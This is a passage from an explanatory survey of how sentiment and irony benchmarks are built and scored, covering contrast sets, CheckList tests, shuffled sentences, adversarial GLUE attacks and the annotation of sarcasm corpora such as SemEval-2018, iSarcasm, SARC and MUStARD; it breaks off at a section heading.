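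The ScandEval paper's table of label translations gives "Positiv" as the German word for negative and "Negativ" as the word for positive, and it reverses the Dutch labels too. This may be a misprint in the table. If the test used these translations, the examples in the prompt would have taught generative models the wrong words, and their SB10k scores would be too low. The finding about SST-5 would still hold, because the Danish, Swedish and Norwegian labels are correct and generative models had no clear lead in those languages either.

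### Reading a table of scores

The ScandEval leaderboard ranks models by a "mean rank score" over four tasks: sentiment, finding names, judging grammar and answering questions about a text. On each task, the best model gets 1. Going down the list, when a model is significantly worse than those above it, ScandEval adds the gap to its score, measured in standard deviations of all the models' results. The mean rank score is the average over the tasks, and lower is better. In the German ranking of 2024, the encoder GBERT-large had 1.17, GPT-4 had 1.49 and GPT-4o had 1.82. SB10k, the sentiment task, makes up only a quarter of each score, so GBERT-large's lead does not show that it was better at sentiment.

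The suite, now called EuroEval, has since grown. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, a 2026 case study of Icelandic tests, counted 18 European languages on the EuroEval leaderboard. EuroEval still fine-tunes encoders and prompts generative models, so neighbouring rows may compare a model trained on the task with one that was only prompted. The fine-tuned models also score below their best in this setup. BERT scored 4.5 points lower on SST-2 with 1,000 training examples than with the full set. The Icelandic study also found that EuroEval calls some tests "unofficial", apparently leaves their results off the leaderboard, and does not explain on its website how it chooses them.

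The "sentiment" column in Pfister and Hotho's results averages three tasks that can require different skills: judging sentiment towards Deutsche Bahn overall, towards 20 aspects of its service, and towards aspects of hotels. GBERT-large scored 0.694 in this column and the smaller GBERT-base 0.592. On toxic and offensive language, the smaller model scored higher, with 0.548 against 0.433. Pfister and Hotho used the same settings and a single random seed for every model, so an unlucky training run could account for part of these differences.

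Large results tables can also contain a lot of redundant information. Wunderle and colleagues looked for small groups of tasks that would reproduce the ranking of their 38 models on all 37 tasks. The ranking on a single task, recognising which of 60 things a user wants from a voice assistant, had a correlation of 0.969 with the full ranking. Using three tasks raised this to 0.990. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team chose the tasks to fit this ranking and tested them on the same models. They still suggest that tasks with little connection to sentiment could largely predict a model's rank on a sentiment test, so that rank is weak evidence of a specific skill at reading opinions.

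The tasks that separated the models best mostly had many possible answers, but on the binary task of detecting calls to action, the two best models scored 0.953 and 0.952. SST-2 has the same limitation. It has two labels and most systems score near the ceiling, so the remaining differences depend on a few dozen sentences.

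## What happens when the test sentences are changed

High accuracy on SST-2 doesn't show which parts of a sentence a model used. In most reviews the opinion words, the tone and the topic all suggest the same label, so a model that interprets the sentence and a model that relies on a few words will usually give the same answer. Researchers can tell them apart by changing a sentence in a known way, working out how a reader would label the new version, and checking whether the model's answer matches that label.

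### One sentence, four changes

The table shows four changes to an invented review sentence. The last column gives the answers of a simple program that looks only at opinion words.

| Change | Sentence | A reader | The program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Nora Lind is wonderful in this film." | positive | positive |
| Negation | "Nora Lind is not wonderful in this film." | negative | positive |
| Opinion word swapped | "Nora Lind is dreadful in this film." | negative | negative |
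| Name changed | "Clara Holm is wonderful in this film." | positive | positive |
| Words shuffled | "Film in wonderful this Lind is Nora." | unclear, probably positive | positive |

Of the three changes, only negating the sentence reveals this fault in the program. Changing the name would reveal a different fault, such as a learned association between one actor and bad reviews. The shuffled sentence has no agreed right answer, so the result is harder to interpret.

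A useful set of tests needs some changes that reverse the correct answer, such as adding a negation, and some that don't, such as replacing a name. With only name changes, a program could pass every test by always giving the same answer, and with only negations, it could pass by switching its answer after any edit.

### Reviews edited to reverse their label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite positive IMDb film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The team gave each of 2,500 reviews to two workers, inspected the results and rejected about 2%. That left 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews, with 488 pairs set aside for testing.

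Some workers swapped opinion words, some changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars", and some put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic. When two people edited the same review, their changes overlapped by only about a quarter on average.

| Classifier | Training reviews | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (word counts) | 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Bi-LSTM (older neural network) | 1,707 original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
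| BERT | 1,707 original | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | about 19,000 original | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| BERT | about 19,000 original and 1,707 edited | 93.2% | 93.9% |

On the edited reviews, the SVM did no better than guessing. It had given high weight to words such as "romantic" for positive reviews and "horror" for negative ones. Someone who turns a bad review of a horror film into a good one has no reason to remove "horror", so the word counts towards the wrong answer. BERT lost only about five points, but training on eleven times as many original reviews didn't narrow the gap. Adding edited reviews to the training data closed it, probably because words such as "horror" appeared there with the opposite label, which made them less reliable clues.

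For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers who knew the datasets well edit the test items. A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of a test item, usually with a different correct label. The team made contrast sets for ten datasets, with 488 altered reviews for IMDb. BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original IMDb test and 84.2% on the altered reviews. On a sample of at least 100 pairs, team members who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the altered versions, so the edits had not made the reviews noticeably harder for people.

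Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model labels every version correctly. BERT's was 77.8%, so it mislabelled at least one version in 22.2% of the pairs. Its error rates on the two versions, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to almost the same figure, so it hardly ever got both wrong. Because the edit reversed the reviewer's opinion, a model that gets exactly one version right has given both the same label, as BERT did on more than one pair in five.

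### Testing one skill at a time

Whole reviews contain many clues, so it is rarely clear why a model fails on an edited one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tests specific skills with short sentences, often made by filling templates with interchangeable words. Its method, CheckList, has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another. A directional test makes a change that should not move the answer in the wrong direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its score more positive.

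The team tested BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, after fine-tuning both on SST-2, where their accuracy was 92.7% and 94.8%. They also tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon as they stood in late 2019. These are failure rates:

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa | Commercial services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain opinion: "I despised that aircraft." | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3–15% |
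| Simple negation: "The food is not poor." | 13.2% | 2.6% | 19–54% |
| Late negation: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8% | 7.2% | 90–100% |
| Distant negation: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 74.0% | 30.2% | 98–100% |
| Question and answer: "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 55.4% | 54.8% | 82–97% |
| Place name changed | 7.6% | 6.4% | 7–21% |
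| Person's name changed | 6.6% | 2.4% | 2–15% |
| Two letters swapped | 5.2% | 3.8% | 6–10% |

BERT's results on negation are surprising, because SST-2 contains many negations. About 18% of the validation sentences have one, and BERT got 91.5% of those sentences right.

Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, offer a likely explanation of how a model can score above 90% on negated sentences without handling negation well. They compared negated sentences that sentiment classifiers had labelled correctly with ones the classifiers had misclassified. In 80% of the correctly labelled sentences, the negation did not apply to the opinion, as in the invented sentence "I had never heard of her, and she is superb." This was true of only 25% of the misclassified ones. A classifier that ignored negation would therefore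 do well on most of the first group. The study used several datasets, so its percentages may not hold for SST-2 alone.

CheckList also helped people who already tested their systems carefully. In a session of about five hours, the team behind Microsoft's service thought of roughly 30 tests, had time to implement about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about.

### Shuffling the words

An early study, *Thumbs up?*, argued that sentiment seems to require more understanding than topic, because keywords alone often identify a topic. On SST-2, however, keywords are a strong guide to sentiment too. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on SST-2, selected validation sentences that each model had labelled correctly, and shuffled the words. Accuracy before shuffling was therefore 100%, and guessing would have given 50%, because the set had equal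 numbers of positive and negative sentences.

| What the team shuffled | SST-2 | CoLA (judging grammar) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 84.0% | 50.7% |
| Groups of two words | 88.4% | 54.0% |
| Groups of three words | 90.6% | 56.4% |

The models also remained confident after single-word shuffling, which lowered the average probability they gave their answers from 0.99 to 0.96. RoBERTa labelled "the film thrilling performances are 's" positive with full confidence.

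Pham and colleagues argue that a system that truly understood language would reject a shuffled sentence or guess at random. That standard seems too strict, because SST-2 has no option to reject a sentence, and most readers would probably also call the scrambled remark about thrilling performances positive. The paper cites experiments in which people tolerated scrambled word order. The result is better evidence about SST-2 than about models' understanding, since a model can usually predict the benchmark's labels without knowing how the words fit together.

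A further experiment supports this. The team first trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from ones with two words swapped, then fine-tuned it on SST-2. The model became more sensitive to word order, with its accuracy on shuffled sentences falling from 84.3% to 77.0%. Its accuracy on normal SST-2 sentences did not improve, averaging 94.2% compared with 94.5% for ordinary RoBERTa.

Pham and colleagues also conclude that a single word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of SST-2's validation sentences, but they could check this for only about 37% of them. They looked only at sentences that RoBERTa had labelled correctly in all five shuffled versions, about 65% of the set, and used a program to find the word that had most influenced each answer. A list of positive and negative words contained 57% of those words, which gives the 37% (0.65 × 0.57). If the listed word was positive, the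 sentence always was too, and if it was negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time. The rest of the 60% is extrapolation. Finding the right word in each sentence also took a trained model.

### Sentences chosen because models fail on them

Researchers can also collect sentences that models already get wrong. Barnes and colleagues trained four classifiers on six English datasets, including the five-class treebank, and kept every test sentence that all four misclassified. An annotator judged the gold labels of 277 of these 1,113 sentences to be clearly incorrect. About a quarter of the apparent failures were therefore probably label errors, a far higher share than in SST-2 as a whole, so someone has to check the labels of such sentences before using them as a test.

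The remaining 836 sentences show what was difficult in 2019. The annotator could give several reasons for one sentence:

| Feature | Sentences |
|---|---|
| No sentiment expressed | 214 |
| Mixed opinions | 185 |
| Unusual spelling or hashtags | 180 |
| Idioms | 132 |
| Negation | 97 |
| World knowledge needed | 81 |
| Sarcasm or irony | 58 |

Some sentences, such as those expressing mixed opinions, are difficult mainly because the labels force a choice. Others require interpretation. For example, "Adam Sandler is to Gary Cooper what a gnat is to a racehorse" contains no ordinary opinion word, so a reader has to recognize that the comparison is an insult.

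*DynaSent*, a three-class benchmark by Potts, Wu and colleagues, uses a model's failures to choose sentences from the start. In the first round, the team ran a RoBERTa classifier on sentences from Yelp reviews. Half of their sample came from sentences that had probably misled the classifier, such as sentences from one-star reviews that it labelled positive. Five crowd workers then labelled each sentence without relying on the star rating, since bad reviews often contain praise.

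For the second round, the team trained a new model with the first-round data added. Workers then edited sentences from real reviews to try to make the model give an answer that they thought other readers would reject. They succeeded about 19% of the time. Five other judgements determined each sentence's label, and only sentences on which at least four judgements agreed could enter the test sets.

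| Macro-F1 | Round 1 test | Round 2 test |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 33.3 | 56.8 |
| Second model | 81.4 | 33.3 |
| Best later model in the paper | 83.1 | 70.8 |
| Estimate for people | 88.0 | 90.0 |

The team chose the test sentences to hold each model to chance, which guaranteed the two scores of 33.3, so the informative rows are the last two. The method also partly determined the estimate for people, which compares individual votes with the majority of those same votes. Since at least four of five votes had to match, the estimate could not have been much lower than 80.

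### Attacks written by programs

An adversarial attack alters a text so that a model's answer changes but a reader's does not. Programs can make such alterations in bulk, for example by replacing a word with a near-synonym or by swapping characters, as in "fo01ish" for "foolish". In *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks, including SST-2, and had people check the results of the automatic attacks.

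Only about 10% of the automatically generated examples were kept, with their original label supported by at least four of five annotators. Programs had removed 60–80% of the examples before anyone read them, because they fooled only one model or changed too many words. Of those that reached the annotators, roughly 30–40% failed for lack of agreement and another 20–30% because the majority chose a different label. So perhaps a third to a half of the examples that people saw were valid, which does not quite support the paper's conclusion that around 90% of all the generated examples change the meaning or mislead people as well as models. Even at that rate, scoring models on unchecked attacks would count many reasonable answers as errors.

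The finished SST-2 part has 1,420 hidden test sentences. BERT-large got 33.0% right, RoBERTa-large 58.5% and ALBERT, the best model, 66.8%. Guessing would give about 50%. BERT scored below chance because the team had kept attacks that fooled a separately fine-tuned BERT, along with RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models. A randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority on 87% of the automatically attacked SST-2 sentences, but the four-vote rule again guaranteed a high figure.

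### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2021 or earlier. *FLUKE* (2025) made similar small changes to sentiment texts and tested newer models alongside BERT. Its "unrobustness" score is a percentage, and lower is better.

| Type of change | BERT | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital letters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Geographical | 5 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
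| Sentiment | 19 | 14 | 11 | 10 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 look better than BERT on spelling and sentiment, but judging by the margins of error, each type of change was tested on only about 100 texts. For changes of sentiment, the ranges for GPT-5 (6–19%) and BERT (13–28%) overlap. The correct label is also more open to dispute after a change of sentiment than after a typo.

*Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) reports a much wider gap between strong and weak models. Its researchers used GPT-4 to reverse the sentiment of messages, mostly by changing keywords, phrases, tone and emoji. Each model's score was its F1 multiplied by the share of messages it answered. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.96 on the original messages and 0.98 on the rewritten ones, while mid-sized and open models dropped sharply, partly because they gave incomplete answers. Because GPT-4 wrote the new messages, they may have used the signals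 that GPT-4 models recognise best.

In 2020 Gardner and colleagues advised against producing contrast sets automatically, because a program that can reliably reverse a label must usually be able to do the task already. By 2025 some models could do the task well enough to produce useful sets. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 altered items for a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers checked 10% of them by hand and judged the quality consistently high. Sentiment tests could use the same method, but experience with Adversarial GLUE suggests that people should check more than a tenth of the items.

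Newly collected sentences are another safeguard against memorised answers. In October 2026, *NEPSEE* tested models on Nepali sentences with a prompt that repeated the instructions given to the human annotators. On three classes, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest macro-F1, about 0.90, but its lead over a fine-tuned Nepali model (0.88) was within the margin of error. This shows that a strong general model can match a specialist on unaltered text without fine-tuning, but not how either would respond to a negation or a reversed opinion.

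Adversarial tests based on SST-2 are still in use. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) used AdvGLUE++, a successor to AdvGLUE, and measured robustness as the drop in accuracy from normal sentences to attacked ones. This drop needs to be read together with the accuracy on normal sentences, because a model that guesses at random will show almost no drop.

### What a failure can mean

Edited texts can be unnatural. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited reviews from originals, it was right 77.3% of the time, so the editors had left traces, and some of the drop in accuracy could come from unfamiliar writing. But readers had almost no extra trouble with Gardner's edited reviews, which suggests the writing was clear enough for the task. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) criticised minimal edits as simplistic and used a language model to make larger, more natural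 ones. In some settings, training on these improved sentiment classifiers more than training on edits by people. Potts and colleagues found that workers who started from a real review sentence wrote longer and more varied examples than those who started from nothing. Many in the second group reused the same trick.

A test designed around one model's weaknesses can make that model look worse than it is. *DynaSent*'s second model scored 33.3 on the second round, well below the first model's 56.8, although it had learned from more relevant data, because the sentences had been chosen for the second model's weaknesses. The same problem affects an experiment by Barnes and colleagues. BERT got 23.0% of the hard sentences right after training on the treebank's sentences and 31.1% after training on its phrases. The improvement is hard to interpret because the way the hard sentences were selected guaranteed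 that the first version would score zero on the 361 that came from the treebank.

Gardner and colleagues avoided this by keeping models out of the editing. Adversarial GLUE instead kept only attacks that worked on several models. These attacks also worked on ELECTRA, which had played no part in the selection. It scored 58.6% on the SST-2 part, almost exactly the same as RoBERTa, so the attacks evidently exploited weaknesses that different models shared.

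Sometimes a model fails because of the format or wording of a test. BERT failed 94.6% of CheckList's neutral sentences, such as "The company is Australian", but its SST-2 training data had no neutral labels. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the model's probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. Missing that range is weak evidence that BERT could not recognise a plain fact. Its failures on the late-negation test are harder to explain this way. BERT made no errors on plain opinions about aircraft, so the change of subject from films to airlines was not the problem. RoBERTa, trained on the same SST-2 labels, failed only 7.2% of the late-negation sentences, so a model trained on film reviews could do the task.

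Finally, a shortcut can be a sound cue. "Thrilling" is good evidence of a positive review, and people rely on such words too. Kaushik and colleagues propose calling a feature spurious if changing it would leave the correct label the same. By this test "horror" is spurious, but "thrilling" is not. The test also counts some useful cues as spurious. Lee, in *A Matter of Opinion*, reports that "still" followed by a comma, as in "Still, despite these flaws, I'd go with this laptop", predicted positive sentiment better than "good" did. Deleting "still" would not make that sentence negative, yet the word often introduces a writer's final verdict, so it is a sensible cue to use. Relying on any of these cues is risky when the rest of the sentence contradicts it.

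### What a pass adds

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, because nobody can test every possible change. A failure shows that a model gets something wrong, but a model that passes may fail on the next edit. Passing can still rule out some explanations for a high score. A model that labels both versions of nearly every edited review correctly cannot be relying mainly on words the editors left alone, such as the film's genre, whereas a model with high SST-2 accuracy could be. Consistency is also hard to reach by luck, since a model that guesses gets both versions right a quarter of the time, and one that ignores the edits never does.

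Success on edited reviews is weaker evidence of understanding if the model trained on the same kind of edits, since it may have learned how editors usually reverse a review's sentiment. To check this, Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on either 3,400 original reviews or 3,400 reviews of which half were edited, then tested both versions on texts from other sources.

| Test texts | Original reviews only | Half edited |
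|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Tweets | 79.3% | 82.9% |

None of these test texts had been edited, so learning the editors' habits would not have helped BERT. It had probably come to rely less on cues that work only in film reviews, which is part of what robust judgement requires.

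## How irony corpora get their labels

The same words can be sincere in one message and ironic in another. Van Hee and colleagues describe irony as language whose actual meaning differs from its literal one. Sarcasm, in the narrower sense, is irony that attacks or ridicules someone, but many researchers use the two words interchangeably. Irony corpora differ mainly in whether their labels record the writer's judgement or a reader's.

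### A thank-you that was not meant

*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) gives the example of a tweet that thanks an author for being "so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings", adds "You did not disappoint!" and mentions catching a flight with plenty of time to read. The writer explained that the thanks were bitter and the mention of the flight was a retort, because the author had scolded them at the signing and accused them of lying about flying to Singapore straight afterwards. Someone in the same queue could have worked this out, but most strangers would take the tweet as sincere praise because nothing in its wording suggests otherwise.

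The tweet has intended irony, because the writer says it was meant ironically, but probably little perceived irony, because few readers would report seeing any. The reverse happens when readers hear mockery in a remark that the writer meant literally. Readers' backgrounds also affect what they perceive. Oprea and Magdy cite a study in which linguists from India relabelled tweets that Americans had labelled, and people of different nationalities disagreed more than people of the same nationality. A model that sees only the text has a fair chance of predicting what readers will perceive, but even a very capable one could not infer the quarrel at the book signing.

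### Tags that writers add themselves

The easiest way to find irony is to search for posts that their writers have tagged. For the 2018 irony contest, Van Hee and colleagues collected 3,000 English tweets containing #irony, #sarcasm or #not. A tag is unreliable on its own, since people also write tweets like "#sarcasm annoys me!", so three linguistics students checked the tweets by hand, each labelling a third of them.

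| Label | Tweets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irony by polarity clash | 1,728 | "I love waking up with migraines #not" |
| Other verbal irony | 267 | "Yeah keeping cricket clean, that's what he wants #Sarcasm" |
| Situational irony | 401 | "Event technology session is having Internet problems. #irony" |
| Not ironic | 604 | "Had no sleep and have got school now #not happy" |

Tweets with situational irony describe an ironic event literally, as when someone reports internet problems at a session on event technology. The contest's binary task still counts such tweets as ironic, so about 17% of the ironic tweets do not test whether a model can tell that a writer isn't being literal.

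Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.72 on a sample of 100 tweets. But the students could see the tags. They considered the tag essential for recognising the irony in 52% of the ironic tweets (Maladry, Cignarella and colleagues, 2024, *Human and System Perspectives on the Expression of Irony*). The organisers deleted the tags before releasing the data, so many labels depended on a word that was no longer in the tweet.

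Maladry and colleagues, whose team included all three organisers of the contest, had one annotator reread all 2,396 ironic tweets without the tags. The annotator saw no irony in 28% of them, which lowers the ironic share of the whole corpus from 50% to 36%. Four annotators read a sample of 200 and missed the irony in 29% on average. Maladry and colleagues conclude that the students had overestimated how much they needed the tag. The true figure could be higher than 28%, because at least one of the four annotators, the lead researcher, knew that the students had called all these tweets ironic.

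Maladry and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 for whether a tweet was ironic, but their four annotators probably agreed less than that suggests. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators was only 0.38, and the two figures should be close. The annotators labelled 153, 110, 158 and 147 of the 200 tweets ironic. With totals that uneven, Fleiss' kappa cannot exceed about 0.70, so 0.38 is the safer figure. The annotators also marked the words that made a tweet ironic, and when two of them both saw irony, they had at least one marked word in common in 78% of cases.

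The organisers had removed test tweets that needed more context, which cut the test set from 958 tweets to 784. The share of ironic tweets fell from half to 40%, so nearly all the deleted tweets must have been ironic. Similar tweets stayed in the training set, so models trained on it learn from some labels that the text alone does not support.

Riloff and colleagues removed the tags from their older collection before anyone labelled the tweets, so *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) classes the labels as perceived sarcasm. Of the 3,200 tweets, Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve 1,832, and the annotators had labelled 58% of the tagged ones not sarcastic. The comparable figure for the 2018 corpus is about 42%, including the 604 tweets that the students rejected even though they could see the tags. People seem to add a tag partly because the words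 alone would not convey the irony.

Reddit users have a similar convention of ending a sarcastic comment with "/s". Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017), in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, used it to collect 1.3 million sarcastic comments for the SARC corpus. The label records intended sarcasm, but only where the writer chose to mark it. Even without the marker, each comment comes with the earlier conversation, its author and its topic, far more context than the contest tweets have.

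A check of samples from SARC found that about 1% of the comments marked "/s" were not sarcastic and about 2% of the unmarked comments were. Marked comments make up only 0.24% of the 533 million in the corpus, so if 2% of the rest are sarcastic, they outnumber the marked ones by about eight to one. Writers who expect everyone to get the joke have no reason to add "/s", so SARC may overrepresent sarcasm that is easy to miss.

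SARC is also missing some of its comments' context. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tasks for language models, includes one based on SARC and reports that many comments make sense only with the image or article that accompanied them. To get examples that stand on their own, it kept only test items that had a reply and were at least 100 characters long, which left 679 of 64,666. This crude filter surely removed many short comments that were clear enough, but a low score on the full test set could partly reflect missing images.

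### Asking the writers and their readers

Oprea and Magdy avoided tags by asking Twitter users to label their own tweets. Each contributor submitted one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets, explained the sarcasm, and rewrote the sarcastic tweet as a plain statement. The tweets had to be at least 48 hours old, so that nobody could write one for the survey. None of the tweets in the finished dataset contained a tag such as #sarcasm, which suggests that tag searches miss a lot of ordinary sarcasm.

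A linguist checked the writers' own labels by reading every sarcastic tweet with its explanation and rejecting those whose explanation was unclear or unjustified. Of 1,236 sarcastic tweets, 777 passed the checks, compared with all but one of 3,708 non-sarcastic tweets. The sarcastic label therefore marks tweets whose writers intended sarcasm and could justify it to a stranger.

Three outside readers also labelled test tweets. The table compares their majority vote with the writers' labels.

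| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Writer: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Writer: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were not meant that way. Oprea and Magdy conclude that researchers should not trust sarcasm labels from anyone but the writer. Their results support a milder view. Kappa calculated from their table is 0.51 between the readers' majority vote and the writers' labels, but only 0.36 to 0.39 between pairs of readers. The majority vote presumably did better because it cancelled some individual readers' mistakes.

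Every text in the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus has labels from both its writer and other people. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, asked 188 people to imagine situations with a friend or colleague called Steve and type a reply. In one, Steve gives them a watering can for their birthday although they own no plants, and someone answered, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." The writers rated how sarcastic each reply had been, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely), only after finishing all their replies, so the question could not prompt them to be sarcastic. Other people then rated the 7,040 replies on the same scale.

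Jang and Frassinelli measured agreement between these observers with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the items identically. It was 0.46 for the part of the corpus with six observers per reply and 0.56 for the part with four, which they call moderate. W does not fall to 0 by chance, however, and its chance level depends on the number of observers, m. A standard conversion gives the average correlation between two observers' rankings:

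average correlation = (m × W − 1) ÷ (m − 1)

Agreement between two observers was about 0.35 with six observers and 0.41 with four, so two observers often disagreed about which replies were more sarcastic. The rating scale may partly explain this, since Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that finer ratings vary more than yes-or-no labels.

Jang and Frassinelli (2025) found that sarcasm missed by observers was strongly associated with a mismatch between how annoyed the speakers felt and how sarcastic their words were. An observer cannot see the annoyance and has to guess it from the situation. In *Context vs. Human Disagreement in Sarcasm Detection*, Jang, Jakob and Frassinelli (2024) showed people replies after a long description of the context, a short one or none. They found that context generally mattered for recognising sarcasm, but agreement between the judges was low.

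### Voices, faces and types of sarcasm

Tone of voice can show whether an ambiguous line is sarcastic. In *Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)*, Castro, Hazarika and colleagues (2019) built the MUStARD corpus from clips of television comedies, including *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Two graduate students watched every clip and could also consult the preceding lines, and a third annotator settled their disagreements. The labels record perceived sarcasm, since no one asked the scriptwriters what they intended.

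Kappa was 0.59 for the other shows but only 0.15 for *The Big Bang Theory*. It rose to 0.23 after the students discussed 20 of their disagreements and labelled the clips again. The students agreed on most clips despite these low figures. In the first round both had called 98% of them not sarcastic, and a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa when one label is so common.

Some researchers use MUStARD's transcripts without the sound or picture. "You did really well" reads as praise, but Castro and colleagues point out that heavy stress on "really" makes it sarcastic. The transcript has the same label even if the students who labelled the clips relied on a tone of voice or a blank face, much as the contest tweets kept labels based on tags that were later deleted.

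*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) divides the sarcasm in MUStARD into seven types. Four annotators labelled each line and kept a label if at least three of them chose it. Otherwise they discussed the line and voted. A fifth annotator then labelled every line independently and reached a kappa of 0.67 with the final labels, but agreement varied greatly by type.

| Type | Definition | Fifth annotator agreed |
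|---|---|---|
| Self-deprecating | mocks oneself | 87% |
| Manic | overexcited and erratic | 75% |
| Raging | exaggerated anger | 71% |
| Obnoxious | rude to others | 67% |
| Polite | insincere courtesy | 57% |
| Deadpan | flat, emotionless delivery | 55% |
| Brooding | frustration behind politeness | 39% |
| Not sarcastic | | 95% |

Polite and brooding sarcasm overlap almost by definition, and a flat delivery is hard to recognise in writing. Gao and colleagues describe all 690 lines from MUStARD as sarcastic, but half are not. The kappa of 0.67 includes the easy "not sarcastic" label, so agreement on the type of sarcasm alone is probably lower.

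### How much evidence a reader wants

Readers can notice the same signs of irony and still give different labels. In *Yor-Sarc*, Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov (2026) had three native speakers label 436 texts in Yorùbá, a West African language. All three agreed on 83% of the texts, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.77, which is high for sarcasm. Yet one annotator called 41% of the texts sarcastic, another 46% and the third 31%. The researchers questioned the annotators afterwards and found that they had recognised the same signs but wanted different amounts of evidence before calling a text sarcastic.

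The numbers support this explanation more strongly than Jimoh and colleagues suggest. They report that two of the annotators disagreed about equally in both directions, on 13 texts one way and 14 the other, and call this essentially random. But one of the two called 179 texts sarcastic and the other 200, so the two directions must differ by 21. The totals and the agreement rates together fix the correct split for each pair:

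| Texts each called sarcastic | Disagreements | Only the stricter annotator said "sarcastic" | Only the more lenient one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 and 200 | 27 | 3 | 24 |
| 135 and 179 | 50 | 3 | 47 |
| 135 and 200 | 69 | 2 | 67 |

The other two annotators also called nearly every text sarcastic that the strictest annotator did. The majority vote therefore mostly matches the labels of the annotator who was second strictest, whom the other two outvoted on only 4 of the 436 texts. With a different third annotator, the gold labels could have changed noticeably even if nobody had made a mistake.

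If a corpus publishes every reader's vote, researchers don't have to decide in advance how many votes make a text ironic. MultiPICo, the nine-language irony corpus used in the disagreement contest that Leonardelli and colleagues organised, publishes the votes for 18,778 pairs of posts and replies from Twitter and Reddit. About five readers per pair voted on whether they saw irony in the reply. A researcher can count a reply as ironic if at least one reader saw irony, if most did, or only if all did, and check whether a model's score depends on the choice.

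### How common irony is in each corpus

Jang and Frassinelli cite earlier findings that about 8–12% of what people say or write is sarcastic. Most benchmarks contain a much higher share because their makers searched for irony or discarded texts without it. *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (2018) reports that the balanced version of SARC contains 257,082 comments.

| Corpus | Ironic share when collected | Ironic share in the benchmark |
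|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2018 | 80% of tagged tweets | 50%, or 40% in the final test set |
| SARC | 0.24% | 50% in the balanced version |
| iSarcasm | 25%, set by the survey | 17% |
| MUStARD | 5% | 50% |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | 31% (writers) or 34% (observers) | 50% in its makers' experiments |

To balance the contest corpus, Van Hee and colleagues added 1,792 non-ironic tweets by the same users. Castro and colleagues instead discarded most of their non-sarcastic clips. In the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, the sarcastic share depends on the situations, since Jang and Frassinelli had Steve behave in silly or annoying ways in half of the first 32 to provoke sarcasm. It also depends on the rating threshold, since they counted a rating of 4, "somewhat" sarcastic, as sarcastic.

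The share of ironic posts in a corpus affects how reliable a label of "ironic" looks. In *iSarcasm*, outside readers recognised 70% of the sarcastic tweets and wrongly called 13% of the others sarcastic. Because only 19% of the tweets in that sample were sarcastic, 45% of the readers' "sarcastic" labels were wrong by the writers' account. If readers performed the same way elsewhere, about 16% of those labels would be wrong on a balanced test, and about 63% would be wrong if one tweet in ten were sarcastic, as in ordinary talk. Precision and F1 on a balanced irony test are therefore poor guides to how a reader or a model would do on an ordinary stream of posts.

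### Literal and intended polarity

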